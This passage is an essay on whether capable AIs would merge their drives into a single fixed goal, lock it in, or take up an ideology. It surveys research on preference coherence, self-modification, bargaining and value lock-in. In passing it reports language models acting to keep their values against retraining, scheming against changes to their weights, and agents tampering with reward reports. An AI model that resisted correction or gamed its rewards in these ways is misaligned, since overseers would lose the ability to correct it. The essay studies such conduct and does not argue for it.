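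### Speed and strange situations

Ruthenis's other reasons for merging concern performance. The argument is that a mind that has to weigh its drives against each other before every decision will be slower than one that consults a single ranking. But *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* concedes that reasoning from a goal is slow, and that simple habits fitted to their environment often work just as well and much faster.

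People combine deliberate planning with habit. Somebody who decides to make coffee may choose that goal deliberately but leave the muscle movements to habit. Ruthenis expects a capable AI to have roughly this structure, with a collection of learned drives suited to its usual surroundings and something more goal-directed supervising them. The supervisor needs a quick way to settle conflicts, but that could be a rule such as "whichever drive lost last time wins", which doesn't rank the drives.

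A better argument is that explicit goals help in unfamiliar situations. A goal such as avoiding an ambush can still guide a mind when the drive behind it is no use. But ten explicit goals can do this as well as one, so a mind could get this benefit without merging them.

Ruthenis later moved close to this view. In an exchange about value compilation, Ruthenis said that a mind with many drives wouldn't itself want to keep merging its goals into higher ones, but that training would build this process into any sufficiently advanced mind, regardless of what its drives favored. This concedes much of the claim about what everything wants. It also changes the question from what an AI would choose to what sort of AI training produces.

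### Would training do the merging?

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, from December 2022, argues that a strong enough AI would contain an explicit representation of whatever its training process rewards, and would pursue it at the expense of everything else.

The first half of the argument is that if training keeps moving an AI between very different environments, some of them entirely new, only an AI that aims at R itself will score well in all of them. In a single, simple environment, an AI can score well by following a stand-in for R, just as a student who always has the same examiner can do well by learning that examiner's tastes. But with enough variety, every stand-in will eventually stop matching R in some environment, and an AI that follows it will score worse there.

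The second half is that training will sometimes give the AI so few resources that it can succeed only by spending all of them on R. An AI that liked music would spend some on music and fail, and training would weaken that liking a little each time. After enough such failures, the AI would care only about R, and would seize all the resources it could in case it needed them later.

A critic in the comments said the post had blurred the distinction between how an AI organises its motives and what those motives are about. Good scores are evidence of how an AI behaves in training, but minds organised in quite different ways can behave alike there. The critic also suspected that the argument was circular. If someone points to an AI that training failed to turn into an R-pursuer, a defender can always answer that the training wasn't varied or harsh enough. The claim then amounts to saying that training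 strong enough to produce an R-pursuer will produce one.

The AI's own behaviour also affects what it learns, because training can reward only what the AI actually does. In the critic's first example, an AI learning to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners scores points early in training by driving in a circle in a lagoon and hitting targets. This strengthens the habit of circling, so the boat rarely reaches the finish line and the AI gets few chances to learn that finishing is rewarded. In the second example, trainers try to teach MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, to send its king out unprotected. MuZero has learned to keep its king safe, so it never does what would earn the reward, and the training cannot reinforce that move.

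Ruthenis had a reasonable answer to both. In a version of CoastRunners that rewarded winning, the boat might keep its habit of circling before each race, but training would only make the circles shorter, never more artful, because shorter circles interfere less with winning. A MuZero that never earned any reward would never get better at anything else. To develop a taste of its own despite its training, an AI would have to understand and manipulate the training process, and it would first have to acquire the abilities to do so.

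The critic thought that the AI would improve its general problem-solving whatever its goals were, because that skill is useful for nearly any purpose. People's ability to plan came from evolution, which in effect selected for leaving descendants. Yet people use it to plan concerts and bank robberies, and seldom to have as many descendants as possible.

Both sides agreed that an AI in a varied world would need some part that could devise new habits when the old ones failed. Ruthenis argued that this part would have to stand above the drives and be able to suppress them. The critic saw no reason why the drives couldn't use it as a tool, store the habits it devised, and carry on as before. Another commenter in the same discussion asked what the AI would gain from representing R. The commenter suggested that it could aim directly at whatever the situation called for, such as winning the current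 game of Go. That might take up less room in the network, though the commenter didn't treat this as decisive.

The post says that training pushes minds toward becoming wrapper-minds, but that the movement "might terminate at a halfway point", as it did with humans. In the comments, Ruthenis added that even where the rewards in training were somewhat coherent, realistic systems would probably end up with a set of separate goals, as humans may. So even the fullest defence of the idea doesn't predict that an AI will finish training with its values completely merged. An AI that stopped halfway would still have to decide for itself whether to merge the rest.

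### Values about one's own thinking

Some of an AI's values might be about how it thinks, and these could stop it from merging the rest. For example, a deontologist holds that some acts, such as killing or breaking a promise, are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Someone might suggest that all her rules serve one purpose, reducing suffering, and that she should now pursue it directly. She could understand the suggestion and still reject it, because she thinks that treating a promise as a tool for reducing suffering means not taking it seriously.

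She might refuse to unify her values under a common purpose and still have a complete ranking of outcomes. If she would never break a promise for any amount of anything else, she can put every outcome in order by comparing broken promises first and everything else afterwards. But she has no rate at which she would trade one value for another. An AI that resembled her could be very consistent without being anything like a paperclip maximiser.

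Ruthenis thinks people can act roughly like wrapper-minds for a while when something matters enough to them, such as earning their first million or preventing human extinction. Most people don't live that way, in Ruthenis's view, partly because they value changing their minds and contradicting themselves as part of being human. An AI trained on human writing might pick up the same attitude, but it might equally pick up the view that inconsistency is a fault, which is also common in human writing.

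An AI that values its inner variety might still merge its values into one goal if staying unmerged would do enough harm to other things it cares about. For example, it might give up that variety to prevent a catastrophe.

An AI's values also don't cover every case. nostalgebraist describes a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally, and asks what that could literally mean. Would the parent love the child's corpse, which consists of the same matter? If a machine replaced the child's mind with Napoleon's, would the parent love Napoleon? Commenting on the example, Alex Turner described the parent's love as a drive that becomes active in certain situations, mainly ones involving somebody who resembles the child they came to love. On this reading, the love doesn't include a rule for which conceivable beings count as the child.

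To turn such a love into a complete ranking, an AI would have to invent verdicts on many cases like Napoleon's. The critic of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gave a related reason for expecting AIs not to rebuild themselves as wrapper-minds. An AI will have settled on many overlapping goals and will endorse all of them, but these goals don't form a total preorder, which is a ranking that compares every pair of outcomes (allowing ties) and never goes in circles. The AI therefore has no existing single ranking to rebuild itself around.

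I think this is right but incomplete. An AI with no complete ranking could still make one, just as two merging companies with different pay scales can agree on a third. But it couldn't defend the new ranking as simply what it had wanted all along. It might think an invented answer was better than none for the gaps in its old one that it expected to matter, but its values would give it no reason to fill the others.

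Adopting a merged goal might also take more than writing it down. In a comment on nostalgebraist's sequel, lc argued that building a wrapper-mind looks easy. You take an oracle that can answer any question, ask it which action would lead to the most paperclips, carry out the answer, and repeat forever. Pope agreed that this would work if you already had an oracle that could pursue any goal you named. He doubted that you could get one so easily, because a system that has learned to pursue many goals will probably have many goals, and its values will be mixed up with its planning. An AI installing a merged goal in itself would have to separate its values from its planning. Otherwise its old drives would remain under the new goal and could keep influencing its plans.

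### Acting like a wrapper-mind without being built like one

A group can behave consistently even if no member has the group's overall goal. In the same discussion, a commenter called interstice applied this to a whole civilisation. The arguments about consistency suggest that a mature civilisation would act like a wrapper-mind, but it could consist of many human-like AIs that had bargained their way to a stable arrangement. An outside observer might be able to write down a single goal that the arrangement served, even though nobody inside had done so.

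interstice compares this to classical physics, in which you can calculate a ball's path moment by moment from the forces on it, or calculate the whole path at once as the one that minimises a quantity called the action (strictly, the one where small changes to the path make no difference to it). Both methods give the same path. They don't respond to mistakes in the same way, though, when somebody uses the corresponding methods to build a mind. A small error in a wrapper-mind's goal could destroy everything of value, because the whole mind works to push that goal as far as it will go. A small error in the design of the human-like AIs might still lead to a bargain that most of them, and we, could live with. interstice offers this as an intuition, and it could fail if all the AIs had the same error.

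If the same holds for a single AI with many values, it could get most of the benefits of consistency through good bargaining among those values, without replacing them with the formula that describes the bargain.

Nesov agrees that human values aren't like a wrapper-mind's goal, and expects the same of sufficiently human-like AGIs. But he thinks it would be a good idea for people, or those AGIs, to eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe. His reason is that if a wrapper-mind is the most efficient way to use a galaxy's resources, never building one means losing most of what the galaxy could have provided, a loss he calls "merely impossibly sad".

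On this view, an AI could keep its own values and still create a wrapper-mind. But it would have to give the new mind a goal, so the problem of gaps returns. Nesov suggests that the goal could be a description of a civilisation working out what it wants, and the wrapper-mind would carry out the civilisation's conclusions. This would postpone the merging of values, though whoever wrote the description would have to be very careful, since the wrapper-mind would follow it exactly as written.

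### How consistent are today's models?

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models have anything like a single ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a sum of money to events affecting the whole world. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices.

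Models don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the researchers gave each outcome both an average utility μ (mu) and a spread σ (sigma). The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ (phi) is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the bottom of the fraction is also 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

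Utility functions accounted better for the choices of larger models. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Some of the rankings were unpleasant. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

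This is the best evidence so far that AI systems become more unified as they become more capable, and nobody seems to have designed the models to be that way. But the models had to pick one outcome or the other, so the test is bad at detecting gaps in their preferences. If the violin's owner had to choose between the violin and the boat and couldn't say "I don't know", they would choose something. If they always made such choices the same way, such as by picking the more expensive item, their answers would look like a perfectly consistent ranking.

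Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a problem of this sort in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examines how much the results of such surveys depend on their design. When they allowed GPT-4o a neutral answer to questions about lives in different countries, much of the apparent favouritism went away. A neutral answer could mean that the model considers the lives equal, that it has no ranking, or that its developers taught it to answer that way. Improving one option slightly could help distinguish the first two. A model that considered the options exactly equal should prefer the improved one, while a model with no ranking might remain undecided.

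A second line of research points the other way. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

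incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A model with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1 has an incoherence of 10%, and it makes much the same error each time. If the figures were reversed, its incoherence would be 90% and its errors would vary widely from one attempt to the next.

The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimises a given quantity, which is about as close as possible to a pure goal-seeker. As these networks grew, they learned the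 correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

The two results don't really contradict each other, because making a quick choice between two described outcomes is very different from working for hours. A model might rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked, then lose track of that ranking halfway through a long programming task. Variance is also different from having many values. An archer who wants only to hit the bullseye may still scatter arrows across the target, and someone with a dozen conflicting drives may resolve the conflict the same way every day.

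Neither study tested whether a model would want to become more consistent. An AI that noticed its own erratic behaviour would have a reason to reduce it whatever its values were, because random errors don't serve any of them. It could do that without giving up any of its values, by checking its work or by running the same task several times and taking the most common answer.

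## Would it want to fix its goals for good?

An AI that merged its values into one goal would become a wrapper-mind only if it also made that goal permanent. The usual argument that it would do so starts with a thought experiment in which someone offers you a pill that would make you enjoy murder. After taking it, you would enjoy yourself and feel no regret. But you have to make the decision using your current values, and by those values the result would be terrible, so you refuse.

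The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent AI would protect its goals in this way. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument part of his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An agent is more likely to achieve its present terminal goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing.

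The argument doesn't apply to intermediate goals. An AI that wants paperclips can drop its plan to buy a steelworks as soon as it finds a better plan. Bostrom thinks a piece of software could care more about keeping its terminal goals than about surviving. If an AI can copy itself, download skills and swap memories, it may not care which copy carries on, as long as some copy has its goals.

He also lists four situations in which an agent might change its terminal goals on purpose:

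- Others can see its goals and would treat it better if it had different ones. For instance, an agent that really came to value keeping its promises would find more partners.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

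People often seem relaxed about their values changing. Bostrom suggests this may be because we don't know exactly what our values are, so some apparent changes are really discoveries. Other changes are real. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children yet. They may want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or want to be a parent and accept that the love comes with it. They are still judging the change by their present values, as you did with the pill, but they approve of it.

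### Today's goal or tomorrow's

The argument assumes that an AI judges its future by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens if it doesn't. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It compares its options by adding up the utility it expects:

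u(step 1) + γ·u(step 2) + γ²·u(step 3) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, as before. The formula doesn't settle whether u is the agent's present utility function or the one it will have by then. It also doesn't settle whether the agent takes into account that a changed self would act differently. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent:

| Agent | Judges a future step by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing its goal |
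|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or changed self (the result is the same) | Wants to |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | Doesn't mind |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed self | Avoids it |

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug in it. By typing a certain command, the AI can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose that it has ten games left, a win is worth 1 and a loss nothing, and it doesn't discount the future. It expects to win six games if it keeps trying. If every result were worth 1, it would play carelessly and win only one. (The numbers are invented.)

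| | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Games it would really win | 6 | 1 |
| Value to a hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 |
| Value to an ignorant agent | 6 | 6 |
| Value to a realistic agent | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because its future self will give all ten games a score of 1. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well whatever it types, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent sees that it would win five fewer games if it typed the command, so it leaves its goal alone.

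Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of these results. A realistic agent can still change itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent would modify itself only if it expected a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that this assumption is unnecessary, because even a realistic agent that settles ties arbitrarily will make only harmless changes.

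The agent in the model knows what each modification will do, but a real AI may not. The result also covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess AI could keep its goal and still tamper with the program that reports who won.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition. Their work is more useful for identifying what goal preservation depends on. Besides being intelligent, an AI must foresee how a change would affect its behaviour and judge the result by its current goal. They warn that developers who build an agent to maximise its reward at every moment could get the hedonistic kind.

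Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that if an AI gives itself an easy utility function to get a high score, it wanted the high score all along, and winning at chess was only a way to get it. On this view, the hedonistic agent has kept its real goal. It would also have as much reason to defend its new utility function as a paperclip maximiser has to defend its own, so an AI that starts by changing its utility function could still end up with a permanent one.

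### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She knows this, paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day goes to the beach because she no longer cares about the wall.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that she was never irrational. On the first day she had the goal and did that day's painting. On the second day she didn't paint, but she no longer had a goal that required it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable steps towards whatever goals you have, from ends-rationality, choosing goals for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, which they claim doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

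A critic in the discussion under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew that she wouldn't finish it unless she kept wanting one. On this view, means-irrationality consists of failing to take a necessary step, and it doesn't matter that she will have stopped caring about the wall by the time it goes unfinished. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that it would normally be irrational to make sure that you will lack the means to your goal, but that losing the goal itself is an exception, because by the time Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it is no longer her goal.

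That answer works only if Marian wants to avoid failing at goals she has at the time. If she wants the wall to be blue, it makes no difference whether she will still want that on the second day. People who leave money to a lifeboat charity want sailors to survive even after they themselves are dead and have no goals. They would be foolish to sign a will they knew was invalid, even though they would not live to be disappointed. An AI that wanted paperclips in this way would have a similar reason to keep wanting them, because if it stopped, there might be nobody to make them.

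Another commenter expressed the difference in symbols. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the AI's values now and Vₜ its values at time t. The AI might try to maximise either of these:

the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ)

the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

An AI that maximised the first sum would protect its present values, while one that maximised the second would want to switch to values that were very easy to satisfy. The realistic and hedonistic agents differ in a similar way. Southan replied that the paper isn't about hedonistic agents and doesn't predict that any AI will change its goals. It claims only that an AI that gave up a goal would not be irrational, and he agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. He also said timing was no longer really the issue, and the name was left over from an earlier version of the argument.

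A third commenter thought the dispute was about what a goal is. If you tell your boss that finishing a report is your goal but have no desire to finish it, you don't really have that goal. A system with a real goal must have something in it that favours actions expected to achieve the goal, and this would normally count against giving up the goal. Southan accepted that he needed to say more about this.

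He also conceded that AIs might well have self-protecting preferences, since people have them and today's models seem to. Language models have sometimes acted to keep their values when researchers told them that further training would change those values, although a 2025 test of a wider range of models found this in only a minority. Southan still objects that this kind of evidence covers only AIs that resemble minds we know, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover any superintelligence. He may be right that rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will preserve its goals, but that would be little comfort if most of the AIs people build care about what happens in the world.

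### Changing a goal to get a better deal

An AI that judges everything by its present goal may still serve that goal best by changing it. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents who have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one changes its utility function so that it would hate to accept less than $80, and the other can see this, the other will probably settle for $20. If both make the change, neither gets anything.

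Suppose that two unchanged agents would split the money equally:

| | The other agent has not changed | The other agent has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old utility function | $50 | $20 |
| Change it | $80 | $0 |

Let p be the probability that the other agent has already changed. Keeping the old function is then worth 50 − 30p dollars on average, and changing it is worth 80 − 80p dollars. Changing is worth more if p is below 60%.

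If the AI only acted stubborn and kept its old goal, the other agent would see that the AI's utility function still ranked $20 above nothing and would call its bluff. Promises have the same problem. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI would do better to keep the reward, and if Alice foresees this, she won't be nice. An AI that visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word could make the promise believable and end up better off by its old goal.

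Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI will usually want to change its utility function only if the change is an improvement as measured by the current function, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see what it wants. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to impress them, so it would probably keep its goal. If many equally powerful AIs were fighting to survive, each might give up nearly all of its original goal for one that works better in dealing with the others.

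The deals can go badly wrong. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each changing its utility function to value both things equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating would outweigh having no paperclips. After agreeing to both changes, the former paperclip maximiser hates paperclips.

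The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself at the start with a rule against any later change that was bad for paperclips. But that rule would have made it a less reliable ally, because the thumbtack maximiser wants to know that the AI's new concern for thumbtacks will last. Partners will also look for hidden code that could restore the old goal. The AI would have reason to look for it too, since going back would be a loss by its new values. Bargaining can therefore give an AI reason to change its goal and then to make the new one permanent.

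### What would a mind of many drives protect?

The person who refuses the murder pill has many drives, unlike a wrapper-mind, and several of them oppose killing people. Such a mind would resist losing something it cares about, but that doesn't mean it would want to make its whole set of values permanent.

One of the AI's drives might even give it a reason to change another. A smoker who wants to be healthy might gladly take a pill that removed the craving for cigarettes. With work due on Monday, someone's drive to work might give them a reason to weaken the drive for friendship that took them out on Friday. If each drive gives the AI a reason to protect only that drive, the mind as a whole could change a great deal. To keep the whole set, the AI would need to value the set, or have drives that didn't lead it to change one another.

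An AI that is still learning what to value seems to have a stronger reason to fix its goals early. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. But whether it has reason to do so depends on what the learning does. Two AIs might both be devoted to music now, and each have a 40% chance of ending up devoted to silence if it keeps learning.

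The first AI simply values music, but there is a 40% chance that further experience would make it value silence instead. By its present values, a future full of music is worth 100 and a silent one is worth 0. Continuing to learn therefore has an expected value of 60, while stopping now is worth 100, so it stops learning.

The second AI wants to give its users whatever they would want after careful thought. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they would want music and a 40% chance that they would want silence. The right choice would be worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If it commits to music now, it can expect 60. If it first finds out which they would want, and doing so reduces the value by 5, it can expect 95, so it keeps learning.

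The two AIs might behave identically up to this point, but the second one's terminal goal never changes, because silence would be a new answer to the question it was already trying to resolve. Miller and colleagues make the same point about an AI that aims for one outcome if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. This AI doesn't have to change its utility function when somebody proves or disproves the conjecture.

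An AI that has worked out its values from its drives is in some ways like the second AI, because its account of those values is partly a guess. If it makes a wrong guess permanent, it can't correct the mistake later, but if it waits, its values may drift. It would do best to wait as long as it thinks making a mistake permanent is the greater risk, and a very careful AI might wait a long time.

Some minds also value being open to persuasion for its own sake. Someone like this would refuse the murder pill but might read a book arguing that killing is sometimes right, knowing there was a small chance it would convince them. They would accept a change of values that came from an argument but not from a drug. An AI with this attitude would try to protect the way it revises its values from hackers, bribes and accidents in training.

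An AI that revises its goals could still become a wrapper-mind. If it made its method of revision permanent, its one fixed goal would be to act on the method's results. But people can decide that they have been listening to the wrong kinds of argument, and if the AI could revise its method in the same way, nothing in it would be permanent. Its choice would depend partly on whether it trusted the method more than its own future judgement, which the goal-preservation argument doesn't settle.

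### How long could values last?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The paper is mainly about institutions, such as a world government that leaves its essential work to AIs, and assumes AI of roughly human ability. A superintelligence could presumably use the same methods on itself.

Storing the information is the easiest part, because the error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, as long as the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer can destroy every copy on it, so the institution would spread its copies around the Earth and eventually through space.

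A text can survive perfectly and still leave people unsure how to apply it. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing entire minds that understand the original values. When a difficult case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it for a ruling. The copy's values would have had no time to drift, but it might need to learn a lot about how the world had changed, and the way it learned this could influence its answer. The institution could therefore start many copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss their conclusions. If the answer depended on the order, that would suggest something had gone wrong.

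The AIs doing everyday work would need other precautions. The institution could frequently reset them to a thoroughly tested state. If a job required years of experience, less experienced AIs could supervise the one doing it. They might not understand all its decisions, but they could still stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

If a particular argument kept causing these systems to disagree or doubt the original values, the institution could refuse to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy, or all technological progress. This would deal with Salamon's worry about discoveries that upset a mind's goals, but it would mean forgoing a great deal of knowledge. A paperclip maximiser would object only if its ignorance led to fewer paperclips. An AI that valued curiosity or open-mindedness would be giving up part of what it was trying to preserve.

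*AGI and Lock-in* presents its claims about storage and defence against outside threats as more certain than its claims about aligning the AIs and preventing drift. It assigns the most confidence to the claim that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. It also rates a society's ability to remain stable for a trillion years as more likely than not, leaving aside interference from aliens. But these estimates are about what is possible for an institution with no serious rivals, and an AI with rivals might have to keep learning and changing to survive.

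An AI could prevent drift more easily if it kept its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for example in an explicit utility function, because learning new facts and skills would then be less likely to change them. A mind whose values are mixed up with its habits and planning might want to separate them out if it cared a lot about permanence, and this would make it more like a wrapper-mind. But it wouldn't have to reduce its values to one goal, because restarting and comparing copies of a mind can preserve a complicated set of values as well as a simple one.

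An AI could also make its values permanent gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a society could make itself stable for a few decades at first, then for a few hundred years, as it gained better technology and became surer of what it wanted. An AI could likewise make its values a little harder to change each time it reconsidered them and still agreed with them. After enough of these steps, its values might be practically impossible to change, even though it never decided to fix them for good.

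## Could a mind change its values by adopting an ideology instead of rewriting its code?

People can't rewire their own brains, but some change what they live for within a year by joining a religion or a political movement. An AI might similarly change its values by coming across a doctrine about what matters, deciding it was right, and starting to act on it. It would then skip the careful project that Ruthenis and others imagine, in which an AI studies its drives, works out the goals behind them and rebuilds itself to serve those goals.

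An ideology here means an explicit doctrine about what matters that a mind adopts and then uses to judge and override its other drives. It can be religious, political or philosophical, and it doesn't have to be false or harmful.

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis allows that a mind could change its values by adopting an ideology. A planner trying to work out its values will take a shortcut if it finds one, much as a person uses a calculator to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. Examining every drive is slow, and religions and philosophies seem to supply the finished answer. Ruthenis thinks this is how people get "hijacked" by them, and concludes that a mind's final goals may have little to do with the drives it started with.

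The comparison with a calculator makes doctrines seem somewhat easier to check than they are. You can check a calculator by doing the multiplication by hand, or by trying it on problems whose answers you already know. To check whether a doctrine describes your values, you would have to do the long investigation that you adopted the doctrine to avoid.

### How a doctrine takes hold

Nina is a student who cares about her friends, keeps her promises, loves concerts and gets upset when she hears about suffering. She reads a book defending utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally.

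The book appeals to her partly because it gives her a way to compare helping a neighbour with giving to a malaria charity, which she has never known how to do. *Value systematization* calls utilitarianism the clearest human example of many values being absorbed into a simpler one, and compares its appeal to that of relativity in physics. Both give clear answers where older theories were vague.

She then has to accept the doctrine as an account of her own values. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) suggests that people might do this by looking back at what they have done, treating it as the work of a single coherent agent, and adopting that agent's goals as their own. Nina remembers volunteering at a shelter, crying over a report about a famine, and giving up meat. Somebody who wanted only to reduce suffering would have done all of these things, so she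 concludes that this is all she has ever wanted.

That imaginary person would not have spent £300 on concert tickets, but Nina can count the concerts as lapses. *Ah Motiva 2*, a later essay by tsvibt, describes people treating parts of their minds as failed or unfinished attempts at what a stronger mind would do. For example, someone might conclude that God gave them a voice to sing with. They already had the voice, but the idea that it is *for* singing is new, and it may lead them to sing for the rest of their lives. Nina's single-minded past self is also fictitious, but she can become single-minded by acting as if it were real.

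The doctrine soon conflicts with a drive. A friend asks Nina to help her move house on a day when Nina could earn £100 for the malaria charity. Nina strongly wants to help, but she tells herself that this is only a bias in favour of people she happens to know, and goes to work.

People often override their drives for good reasons. Ruthenis's camper, who feels alarmed by crunching noises at night, can ignore the alarm in a forest known to have no predators. But the camper has evidence that the forest is safe, whereas Nina's only reason for discounting her friendship is the doctrine itself. Because she is proud of her new principles and slightly ashamed of her favouritism, the friendship is easier to discount. In the discussion under Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Steven Byrnes notes that wants that fit a person's self-image are generally well placed to suppress wants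 that don't.

After this, Nina keeps giving largely out of habit. Byrnes also suggests that people almost always do what feels rewarding at the time, and that approval can make even the first step of a long plan rewarding, such as starting to save for a house. Nina's new friends admire her for giving, so each donation feels rewarding immediately, long before it helps anyone.

Nina's choices may also change her preferences. Psychologists have studied this effect for more than 60 years by asking people to rate some options, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again. The gap between the ratings of two options is typically larger after the choice than before it (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). Suppose someone rates two charities 6 and 5, chooses the first, and later rates them 7 and 4, widening the gap from 1 to 3. Part of this effect could appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because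 ratings are noisy and a choice gives extra information about what the person already liked. Choosing between two options is also very different from adopting a philosophy of life. But Nina makes hundreds of small choices a year in favour of her doctrine, and each may make the next a little easier.

### Being a wrapper-mind as an ideology

A mind could adopt an ideology about how minds should work. Salamon wonders whether people sometimes calculate expected utility and guard their goals because any clever mind would, or because they happened to discover a simple mathematical theory of agents that do this and took it as a role model. In the second case, they might as easily have found and copied a different theory. She guesses that several theories could each reinforce themselves for a while, since someone who believes in approximating a certain kind of mind will practise thinking that way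 and get better at it.

An AI might also come to resemble a wrapper-mind this way, even if its drives don't favour a single fixed goal and it loses nothing by having several. It could read many times that a rational agent has one utility function and protects it, conclude that it ought to be like that, and start to suppress whatever doesn't fit. This could happen even if the coherence arguments were wrong, as long as the AI believed them.

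Language models have certainly been trained on such writing. Salamon asks whether models that scheme to prevent changes to their weights are converging on what any smart mind would do or copying people's predictions about AI. If they are copying, different predictions would lead to different behaviour.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI systems that behaved well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training that turned the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

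So training a model on documents about AI can change how it behaves. The models were small, though, and training adjusted their weights until they predicted the documents well. They didn't consider a doctrine and decide to accept it, so they were more like children who pick up their parents' religion than like Nina.

### Does the convert become a wrapper-mind?

Two years later, Nina plans her career and spending around welfare and, if asked, says that only welfare matters. But she still has many internal processes that could revise this goal, which a wrapper-mind lacks.

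Nina's friendship drive, for example, is not stored in a single place from which the doctrine could remove it. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt describes a friendship as spread through a person's habits of attention, memories and skills. You notice a friend in the street sooner than an acquaintance. You start cooking a meal the two of you used to make together and miss their help. Each of these experiences can revive a friendship that has faded. Nina could go a year without seeing the friend who moved house, spot her across the road, and find that she cares about her as much as ever.

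Nina's old drives can also still influence her under the doctrine. Utilitarians rarely calculate the effects of every act. They mostly follow rules of thumb that they expect to promote welfare, such as keeping promises and looking after the people around them. Nina may decide that she needs friends to stay cheerful enough to do good. That could be a sound calculation, or she could be justifying her desire for friendship in utilitarian terms. Other people would find it hard to tell which, and Nina may not know either.

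Many people who call themselves strict utilitarians are probably like this. One part of them argues for the doctrine, other parts want other things, and the arguing part wins some of the time. The doctrine has redirected most of Nina's money and may by now be a drive of its own, so it seems too strong to say that her real values never changed and she has only misdescribed them. But that view explains why converts lapse, since their other drives are still there.

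Nina became a utilitarian because of an argument, so she might also stop being one if she hears a better argument or finds that utilitarianism leads to a conclusion she can't accept.

Some doctrines make this harder by treating doubt as a sin or discouraging contact with outsiders. A believer whose drives block doubts comes closer to being a wrapper-mind. But drives that block thoughts can also prevent a mind from adopting a doctrine. *Value Formation* gives the example of a mind that rejects any argument that it must hate its friends. Even strict sects lose members, and their rules against doubt suggest that converts can still doubt.

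### Where an AI could keep a doctrine

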